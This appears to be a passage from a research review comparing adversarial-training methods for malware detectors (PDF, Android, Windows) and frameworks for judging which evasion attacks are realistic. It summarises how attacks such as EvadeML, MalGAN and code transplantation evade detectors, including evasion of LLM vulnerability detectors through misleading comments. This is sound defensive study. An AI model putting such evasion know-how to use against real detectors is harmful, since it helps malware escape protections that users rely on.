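The third position rests on the prediction that a classifier trained on simulated feature vectors should withstand working malware about as well as one trained on working malware, even if no file could produce some of those vectors. Tong, Li and colleagues tested this with one PDF detector and one attack in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017), the first draft of their paper on conserved features. The 2019 version covers four detectors and six attacks.

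### Four PDF detectors and EvadeML

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a file's structure. SL2013 uses only object paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files, chosen from more than 9 million paths found in about 659,000 PDFs. Hidost merges similar paths, partly to make harmless files harder to imitate. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which examines content and metadata. PDFRate-R uses numbers such as the count of JavaScript entries, while PDFRate-B turns each number into a yes or no.

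The main attack, EvadeML, sees only a detector's score. It deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a PDF, then uses the sandbox to check that the result is still malicious. Its designers had picked 500 malicious files that the sandbox recognises reliably, so the results may not extend to malware that hides from sandboxes. From these files, Tong and colleagues used 40 for retraining and 100 others for testing. They define robustness as the share of the 100 test files for which EvadeML fails to find a working, evasive version. (One sentence in the paper defines it the other way round, but the explanation after it and the results use this meaning.)

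| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature vectors | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

EvadeML's designers had reported that all 500 files evaded SL2013. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug that made EvadeML score the wrong feature vectors.

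For SL2013 and Hidost, retraining on unconstrained feature vectors helped a great deal but left a large gap. With 100 test files, the 95% confidence interval around 62% is about 52% to 71%, well below the 96% that SL2013 reached after retraining with EvadeML. The differences between 96%, 98% and 100% could easily be due to chance.

Retraining SL2013 with EvadeML took ten rounds and, according to the 2017 draft, several days. EvadeML kept finding many new evasions in the early rounds and began to fail clearly only after the sixth, so a defender who stopped after one or two rounds would have gained little.

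Fixing the conserved features closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. The exact figures are less certain, because the draft reported 94% for SL2013 instead of 87% and the results depended on which features Tong and colleagues fixed. When they fixed only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might have done, SL2013 rose to 100% but Hidost reached only 53%, lower than the 70% it reached with nothing fixed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on small changes to the list of fixed features is mixed.

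### The cost in false alarms

Hardening can make a detector less accurate on ordinary files, so Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors on 5,276 malicious and 4,459 harmless PDFs that had not gone through any attack. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. SL2013 kept an AUC above 99.9% after retraining with EvadeML, while retraining on feature vectors lowered it, though it stayed above 99%.

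Even a small drop in AUC can matter, because AUC covers every possible false-alarm rate and a malware detector is useful only at low ones. A detector with an AUC of 99% could in principle miss every malicious file at any false-alarm rate below 1%. After feature-space retraining, Hidost lost a significant part of its detection rate in that range. PDFRate-R became perfectly robust, but it lost detections at false-alarm rates below 1.5%, and its AUC fell to just under 99%, compared with more than 99.99% after retraining with EvadeML.

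Holding the conserved features fixed removed most of this loss. AUC was above 99.9% for SL2013 and PDFRate-B and about 99.8% for Hidost, though at very low false-alarm rates Hidost still detected fewer malicious files than the version retrained with EvadeML. This fits the toy bot example, in which training on useless accounts led the detector to flag newcomers.

The robustness figures don't account for false alarms. EvadeML set the threshold at a score of zero for every classifier, regardless of the resulting false-alarm rate. A classifier that flags more files of every kind is harder to evade, so the gaps in robustness might be different if all the classifiers had the same false-alarm rate.

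EvadeML never evaded a detector that checked only whether a PDF contained JavaScript, or a version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features. But when each flagged 4% of harmless files, the JavaScript detector missed 14% of malicious ones and the eight-feature version missed 11%.

### Attacks the defender did not train on

Because a defender rarely knows which attack will come next, Tong and colleagues tested the hardened detectors against five further attacks. Retraining with EvadeML did much worse against these.

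Two of the attacks, Mimicry and the stronger Mimicry+, make a malicious PDF resemble chosen harmless ones. Mimicry had little effect on the PDFRate detectors hardened with EvadeML, but Mimicry+ got past the hardened PDFRate-R most of the time. The PDFRate detectors retrained on feature vectors withstood both attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add features found in harmless files, reduced the robustness of the EvadeML-hardened detectors to 0% in most cases, while the detectors trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%.

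The Reverse Mimicry attack starts with harmless files and inserts malicious code. It defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors. It also evaded some detectors that used only conserved features, because SL2013 and Hidost don't record every path where JavaScript can appear. Hidost did almost 20 percentage points better when it used all its features and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed.

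The last attack hides the conserved features from the detector by exploiting a flaw in how PDFRate extracts features. A classifier using only those features fell to 0%, and the EvadeML-hardened PDFRate-R fell to 30%. Both PDFRate versions retrained on unconstrained feature vectors stayed at 100%, and PDFRate-B retrained with conserved features fixed reached 98%. Conserved features can therefore help in training even when an attacker can hide them, because the trained classifier also uses the other features.

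The toy bot detector suggests why training on one real attack may protect so narrowly. Suppose an attack always begins by obtaining both replies. A detector retrained on its successes might flag every account with a link and two replies, which would stop this attack completely. But an owner who obtains one reply and waits four steps still scores 0 and gets through. A feature-space search that can set age and replies to any value would find an account like this in the next round, so the defender could train on it.

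The comparison may have been uneven, though. To save time, Tong and colleagues limited retraining with EvadeML to 40 starting files, while feature-space retraining apparently started from all 5,586 malicious training files. Some of the broader protection from feature-space retraining may come from the number and variety of its examples. Real attacks could also provide these, but would take longer. MalGAN is also weak evidence about real files because it produced feature vectors rather than files. Tong and colleagues counted it as realizable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

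### Text, botnets and Windows programs

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran similar comparisons on other kinds of data. They hardened some models with unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, and others with the same number of realistic examples, which take longer. They then tested the models with realistic attacks. The table gives the share of attacked examples that each model still classified correctly.

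| Data | Test attack | Original | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76% | 75–77% | 95% |

In the text experiments, one model trained on unrealistic examples with misspelled words and the other on realistic examples with synonyms. The second model was better protected against PWWS, a synonym attack that neither had trained on. Unlike in most of the PDF tests, training on one realistic attack helped against another, but both attacks substitute synonyms. Generating four times as many misspelled examples did not help.

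For botnet traffic, training on unrealistic examples protected the detector completely against FENCE, although none of those examples obeyed the known rules of network traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks altered the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than any other feature, and moved the examples in nearly the same direction. A model trained on either attack could therefore learn to resist both. But FENCE also alters feature vectors, although it follows the rules of real traffic, so the result shows that training against one feature-space attack can protect against a stricter one. Nobody tested the detector on altered traffic.

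The Windows result is the strongest evidence against feature-space training. None of the three kinds of feature-space training measurably improved robustness against AIMED, which modifies real programs and checks them in a sandbox. One of the three used examples from the evolutionary search by Simonetto and colleagues, with rules about the file format and relations between features. All the search's vectors obeyed the rules, but training on them left robustness at about 76%, and raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. The search also saved little time, taking 36 seconds per example compared with 45 for AIMED.

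But this experiment differs from the PDF study in ways that have little to do with realism. On average, the feature-space attacks moved a file about 2% of the way to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, while AIMED moved it 42 times that distance. The simulated attacker in the PDF study had almost no limit on distance. Dyrmishi and colleagues also computed one set of vectors against a neural network, then used it to train a random forest. They retrained the Windows detector only once, whereas SL2013 needed several rounds of retraining before EvadeML began to fail.

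The rules also covered whether the file was valid, not which features its malicious function needs. The experiment therefore shows that small, valid-looking changes can be useless for training, but it doesn't test the third position. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) complain in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that research has often examined factors such as the realism or confidence of training examples in isolation. In the Windows experiment, the unrealistic examples were also the low-confidence ones, so we can't tell which property made them useless.

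### Editing reports instead of programs

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it touched and the system functions it used. They hardened one version with gradient-based changes to the model's inputs and another with changes that a real program could cause. A learning agent chose the feasible changes. It could add entries to a report and rename things such as files, but it could not remove anything or replace a system function. When it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report.

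They then trained a new agent to attack each version, allowing up to 1,000 changes per report. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model, 72.2% after gradient-based training and 0% after training on feasible changes. When the limit was raised to 2,000 changes, the rates were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%. All three versions were about 99% accurate on unaltered reports.

The gradient-based training had no rules about what malware needs to function, and the test agent had the same moves as the agent used in the successful training. The result therefore shows that a defender who knows the attacker's moves should train on them, but it provides little evidence about moves the defender has overlooked.

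It also supports the first position less than the paper's title suggests. The full title describes hardening "through the problem space", but the agent edited reports, not programs. Building and running every altered program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defender needs only features that correspond to realistic changes, and they checked by hand, on a few programs, that such changes were possible. This is close to the third position, but the rules are richer than a list of features to hold fixed. For example, they allow substitution, which conserved features can't represent.

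### Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues used seven Android detectors to study the problem of unfamiliar attacks. They trained each detector for 15 rounds against either their own attack, REPLICANT, which learns a general strategy for choosing changes, or the search method from the 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attacks drew on the same collection of transplantable code. The table shows each attack's average success rate across the seven detectors after training.

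| Detector trained against | Success of the 2020 method | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training against the 2020 method produced some very narrow defences. A random forest trained this way let the same attack through 7.8% of the time but REPLICANT 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied each attack's changes are. The 2020 method always takes the change that looks best, so it keeps drawing on a small part of the collection, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. This supports the idea that EvadeML retraining was fragile because its examples were too few and too alike, rather than because they were real.

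Even varied training protected only against attacks that used familiar code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on it when the attacker and defender had the same half of the code collection, but 91.3% of the time when the attacker had the whole collection. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month after training. Averaged over three years, though, the score was slightly higher than without hardening.

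The study includes no detector trained on unconstrained feature vectors, so it doesn't show whether the broad protection in the PDF experiments would carry over to Android. Its attacks also rely on a record of the features that each piece of code adds. Scano and colleagues found that such records missed most of the actual changes, so the hardened detectors might respond differently to the finished apps.

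A defender can also change the features instead of simulating attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) wanted detectors to depend less on spurious correlations, the accidental differences between malware and harmless apps that make features brittle. For example, if much of the malware in the training data came from one app market, a detector may treat any sign of that market as suspicious.

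Their method finds the features that correlate most strongly with others, groups the remaining features around them, and trains the detector on these groups. They expect an altered app to resemble the original malware more closely when represented by these groups, because the groups reflect functions such as sending a text message. The method improved Drebin's robustness to realistic attacks by up to 55% compared with Sec-SVM.

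This is further evidence that work on feature vectors can help against realistic attacks. But 55% is the best case, and the comparison is with a hardened linear model, not with a detector trained on real attacks. The groups also come from correlations in past data, which can't show whether an attacker could break the groups up.

### Does the type of feature explain the results?

The PDF results seem to differ by type of feature. Training on unconstrained vectors fell short for both structure-based detectors but succeeded for both content-based ones. Tong and colleagues suggest that the nature of the feature space explains the difference.

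PDFRate has only 135 features, compared with 961 and 6,087 for the structural detectors, so the number of features could matter as much as their type. Hidost is also a revision of SL2013, so the two structural results are not fully independent. PDFRate-B did not need hardening against EvadeML, so only PDFRate-R shows a large improvement from unconstrained training on content features.

Converting numeric features to binary ones alone raised the result from 2% to 100%, with the same underlying measurements. This may be because adding more of something already in a file raises a count but leaves a binary feature unchanged. However, binary features don't protect classifiers in general, since SL2013 and Hidost also use them and were easy to evade.

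Overlap between the simulated and real attacks explains more of the evidence than feature type does. Training on unrealistic attacks worked for botnets, where the simulated and real attacks relied on the same feature. It failed for Windows malware, where the two attacks made changes of very different sizes and in different directions. For SL2013 and Hidost, the unconstrained search altered features that EvadeML had to leave unchanged, and holding those features constant greatly improved the results. Feature type still matters because it affects which changes a simulation is likely to get wrong.

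However, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the overlap in only three domains, and only after they knew which training had worked. A better test would measure the overlap first and use it to predict how well each detector will resist attacks. Overlap with one known attack also doesn't guarantee protection against the next, as with the detectors hardened with EvadeML.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

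Rullo points out that the few studies of adversarial training against malware have mostly used the same attack for training and testing. One exception, by Zainab and colleagues, found that hardening helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against varied attacks. The PDF study is another exception, but it probably used a different number of starting files for each training method.

A fair test would train copies of the same detector on unconstrained vectors, on vectors with conserved features fixed, on vectors limited to the effects of known edits, and on real altered files that still work. Another copy would be trained on several real attacks, to separate the effect of realism from the effect of variety. Each copy should get the same starting files and the same number of new examples. A second comparison could give each method the same computing time, since feature-space training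 is attractive mainly for its speed.

The researchers would then set every copy to the same false-alarm rate and attack it with methods that none of the training had used. They should tailor each attack to the weaknesses of the copy it targets, and count only files that pass a test of preserved behaviour. Some attacks should use file changes missing from every training set, because the Android results show that protection can disappear quickly when the attacker has new material.

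The test also needs about 150 independent malicious files per detector, rather than 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 87% and 96%, and more to detect smaller differences. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since the changes in SL2013's and Hidost's results suggest that small differences in set-up can matter. Running the test on both PDFs and Android apps, with binary and numerical versions of the same features, would show whether the answer depends on the type of feature.

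## Which published attacks count as valid under each framework

In their 2020 paper, Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks on images, faces, audio, text, source code, PDFs and programs, describing each in terms of the four constraints. They don't label any attack valid or invalid, but their entries on preprocessing come close to doing so.

The entries for three attacks (on images, text and Android apps) show no explicit consideration of preprocessing. Three more, on face recognition, PDFs and Windows programs, don't withstand the operations or conditions listed for them. For instance, the eyeglass frames that fool face recognition can fail under particular lighting or at particular camera distances. An audio attack survives MP3 compression but not playback over the air, which it would have to survive to reach a voice assistant across a room. The remaining four of the eleven attacks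 withstand everything listed for them.

One of the four, by Rosenberg and colleagues, attacks Windows malware detectors by inserting no-op API calls, which do no real work. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise this attack elsewhere in the same paper because a filter could remove the no-ops. The attack's entry shows no problem only because the list in that entry omits this filter.

### Seven attacks, four standards

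Besides Rosenberg's attack, the table below includes four others from that comparison: Carlini and Wagner's bounded pixel changes, the genetic search on PDFs (EvadeML), the authorship rewriting by Quiring and colleagues, and the 2020 code transplantation. The other two are the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which declares extra items in an Android app's manifest, and MalGAN, a neural network that generates feature vectors. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a position's definition. The other verdicts follow what the position's proponents have written about the attack.

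| Attack | Four constraints | Reachable at a cost | Conserved features fixed | Evades and works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel changes | Passes if Λ is empty* | Passes* | A model of an attack, not a realizable one | Passes if the attacker submits the image file* |
| Manifest additions | Fails if a filter strips unused permissions | Passes* | Passes | Fails until someone builds the app* |
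| No-op calls | Fails if a filter removes no-ops | Passes* | Passes* | Passes* |
| Genetic search on PDFs | Fails if a filter removes the font clue | Passes, perhaps not at the lowest cost* | Passes | Passes* |
| MalGAN | Fails, because there is no file* | Passes only if the nodes are vectors* | Passes | Fails, because there is no file* |
| Authorship rewriting | Passes | Passes* | Passes* | Passes* |
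| Code transplantation | Passes by construction, according to its designers | Passes if the app works* | Passes if the app works* | Published code fails, repaired code passes for most apps |

Authorship rewriting is the only attack that is unconditionally valid under every framework. Its edits preserve behaviour by construction and do not change layout, and its designers had people judge the results in a small study.

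### Where the verdicts differ

Pierazzi and colleagues object to the manifest additions because a check for unused permissions or undeclared classes could remove them. This objection no longer applies if the defender runs no such check and Λ is empty. If the defender does run one, the attacker can still reach the altered app at the same cost under the cost view, but the classifier receives a cleaned copy, so the app may no longer meet the goal.

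The other dispute is whether an attack can count as valid if nobody has built the modified app. Scano and colleagues cite Grosse's work as an example of changing feature values without producing the corresponding apps. Tong and colleagues agree that nobody implemented Grosse's attack in actual malware, but they call it realizable because it only adds features that don't interfere with those already present. They accept a good argument that an attacker could build the app, whereas under the fourth position the attack would be valid if and only if someone built the app and it worked. Scano and colleagues' own attack adds permissions to the manifest, so the criticism made under the first position applies to part of it.

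The frameworks differ most on MalGAN. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and sees its verdicts, and the network learns which features to add to a malicious vector. Tong and colleagues accept the attack even though it produces no file, because it only adds features. Under the first position, there is no T(z), so the tests in Υ and Π cannot be applied. At best, the vector shows that the necessary condition for an attack holds.

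Even the third position's formula doesn't fit MalGAN perfectly. If a MalGAN vector adds a conserved feature that the original file lacks, it breaks the equality constraint, although the addition doesn't disable the malware.

Kulynych and colleagues exclude evolutionary attacks from those their framework can express, but the exclusion concerns how the attacker searches, so the cost view can still represent the files that EvadeML's genetic search produces. EvadeML makes each file through a series of insertions, deletions and swaps, and it stores the series that succeed. Each series is a path in a graph whose edges are those three moves. Adding up the edge costs along the path gives an upper bound on the minimal cost, though not the minimum itself. The objection under the first position is to the font clue, which is a brittle feature.

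Whether an attack that changes pixels is valid depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can change every pixel, but someone who wants to fool a car's camera has to change the road sign. Tong and colleagues regard physical attacks, such as changing the sign, as the counterpart of realizable malware. They leave open whether training on small pixel changes protects against physical attacks.

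### Does the number of changed features matter?

Grosse and colleagues limit their attack to 20 changed features. This limit should favour Sec-SVM, which is designed to make attackers change more features. In Scano and colleagues' experiments, a feature-space attack needed an average of 1.0 change to evade Drebin and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM.

A limit of 20 changes easily allows 6.2, but it would rule out the more than 50 that Pierazzi and colleagues found were needed on average against Sec-SVM. Their attack only adds features, while the 2026 feature-space attack can also hide them. The training data also differed. When Scano and colleagues ran the repaired 2020 attack on their own data, it changed 26.6 features on average. The number of changes needed therefore doesn't depend only on the detector.

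Pierazzi and colleagues argue that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. They note that the apps that evaded Sec-SVM had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded Drebin. Feature counts can also understate large differences between files. In the 2026 re-test, transplantation enlarged apps by an average of 23.87%, compared with 0.17% for Scano's smaller edits. Growth differed 140-fold, but the number of changed features differed only about 20-fold on Drebin.

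Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) rely on a feature count when they criticise an earlier transplantation attack by Yang and colleagues, because the number of changes matters when each one risks breaking the app. Yang's attack tended to break apps after ten or more modifications. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that it probably couldn't evade Sec-SVM, since that would take more than 50.

The cost view accommodates both arguments. If the attacker makes n_i changes of kind i at a price of p_i each, a budget B requires

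Σ p_i n_i ≤ B

If every change costs the same amount p, a budget of B allows at most B/p changes. This limit stops mattering as p approaches zero. When prices differ, just counting changes can be badly misleading. For example, at the 2018 rates that Kulynych and colleagues used, one reply cost as much as 80 likes.

If each change to an app costs one cent, using Sec-SVM instead of Drebin raises the average cost of evasion by 5.2 cents. If each change takes $50 of a programmer's time, the increase is $260, which would deter many attackers. More changes also make the app more likely to break. If each change independently has a 2% chance of ruining the app, about 88% of apps survive 6.2 changes but only 58% survive 26.6.

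The kind of change an attacker makes can matter more than the number of changes or how hard they are to make. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lets attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector always evaded Sec-SVM but never evaded MalSets (the paper's own detector) or any of the other monotone detectors tested. For each of its internal measures, MalSets keeps only the strongest signal from any feature, and it gives no measure a negative weight. Additions therefore can't lower the score, even if the limit is raised from 100 to 10,000.

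This protection reduced MalSets' F1 score from 48.1% to 38.4%, and it covers only attacks that add features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but they treat such attacks as out of scope and call removing malware features without breaking the malware an open problem. Scano's attack hides some features and usually keeps the app working, so it would be an obvious next test for MalSets.

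### How current papers state their threat models

The four constraints have become a standard reference in work on Android malware, but researchers use them in different ways. Herzog and colleagues adopt all four and state precisely which transformations they allow. If E(z) is the set of features extracted from an app, they require

E(z) ⊆ E(T(z))

so that nothing the extractor found in the original may disappear. They also list what each of their five attackers knows.

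However, they calculate success from the feature changes that earlier researchers recorded for each piece of code. In Scano's re-test, such records missed most of the actual changes, so the success rates against ordinary detectors could change if someone built the apps. The result for monotone detectors is more reliable because unrecorded additions can't lower these detectors' scores either.

McFadden and colleagues also adopt the four constraints and, like the 2020 paper, rely on transplanted code to meet them by construction. They list robustness to preprocessing as a requirement but give no separate reason to think transplanted code meets it.

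Scano and colleagues explicitly relax the list of conditions, and other researchers write conditions for the type of artifact they study. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) studies a language model that classifies PowerShell scripts. An altered script counts only if its syntax is valid and checks find the same web addresses, file paths and, where relevant, encoded commands as in the original. These checks are specific enough for others to repeat, but they inspect the script's text and could miss a change that appears only when the script runs.

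*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) has a weaker condition, as its title suggests. The attack renames identifiers or places misleading text in comments, unused macros, disabled sections or branches that never run. A standard C preprocessor deletes comments, unused macros and disabled sections. If the defender ran one before the detector, these three kinds of change would fail the first position's preprocessing constraint. Under the fourth position, all five kinds could pass if the defender runs no preprocessor and the vulnerability remains.

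Work on network intrusion often stays in feature space. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* moves each attack's adjustable features part of the way towards the average of harmless traffic, μ. Before corrections that keep the values plausible, the altered vector is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

The paper acknowledges that its constraints don't guarantee a realizable attack. It also notes that at ε = 1, all 15,000 altered examples have the same adjustable features, so the test records the same decision 15,000 times, not 15,000 independent results.

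### What makes two results comparable

The toy bot detector shows how much a threat model has to specify. Suppose the owner can wait at a price of 5 per step and buy up to two replies at 1 each. The budget is 12, the account must keep its link, there are no filters or moderators, and the owner knows the detector's weights. The cheapest evasion costs exactly 12, so the attack succeeds. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

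| Part of the threat model | Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | The owner can't obtain replies | Fails, since waiting alone lowers the score only to 1 |
| Prices | A step of waiting costs 6 | Fails, since evasion now costs 14 |
| Behaviour tests | Nobody checks the link, and deleting it is free | Succeeds for 2, with a useless account |
| Filters | The platform deletes every bought reply | Fails, since the budget covers only two steps of waiting |
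| Reviewers | Moderators remove accounts with nonsense replies, and sensible ones cost 2 each | Fails, since evasion now costs 14 |
| Attacker knowledge | The owner doesn't know that replies count and only waits | Fails, with a score of 4 after two steps |

The detector is the same in every row. A success rate published without these six items could describe any of them.

Attacks tested under different conditions can sometimes still be compared in one direction. Extra moves, lower penalties on moves or more knowledge can't worsen an attacker's best possible result, and stricter behaviour tests or reviewers can't improve it. An attack that has fewer moves and less knowledge, faces stricter tests, and still succeeds more often against the same detector on the same samples is therefore the more impressive result. The filters must also be the same, because a filter that strips suspicious links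 from the copy the detector sees can help a bot evade detection.

Published attacks often differ in both what the attacker sees and what the attacker can change. Scano's black-box attack evaded Drebin with 94% of its apps on one dataset, a figure Scano and colleagues lower to 86% to allow for broken apps. McFadden's attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors. Scano's attacker sees the detector's score and can hide features, while McFadden's sees only the verdict and can only add features. Because of these differences, the figures wouldn't show which search method is better even if the detectors and data were the same.

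McFadden and colleagues complain that earlier papers often introduced new changes together with a new search method, so readers couldn't tell which was responsible for the improvement. In their own study, they give every attack the same set of changes and the same knowledge. Herzog and colleagues likewise give their attackers one shared collection of code and vary their knowledge and strategy. Against detectors without the monotone property, adding random pieces of code with no knowledge of the features succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, and full knowledge raised this to 96.4%.

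Attackers who use the same collection can have different options, depending on which features the detector reads. The 33,280 pieces of code in Herzog's study produce 7,694 distinct changes for detectors that read every feature string, but only 3,143 for those limited to a fixed list of 10,000 features. Researchers should therefore describe the moves as changes to the artifact and report how many the detector can distinguish.

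They also need to give the starting samples and the false-alarm rate. Several of these studies attack only malware that the detector already catches, so a weak detector and a strong one are tested on different sets of files. As *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* notes, a detector that labels every input an attack would seem perfectly robust.
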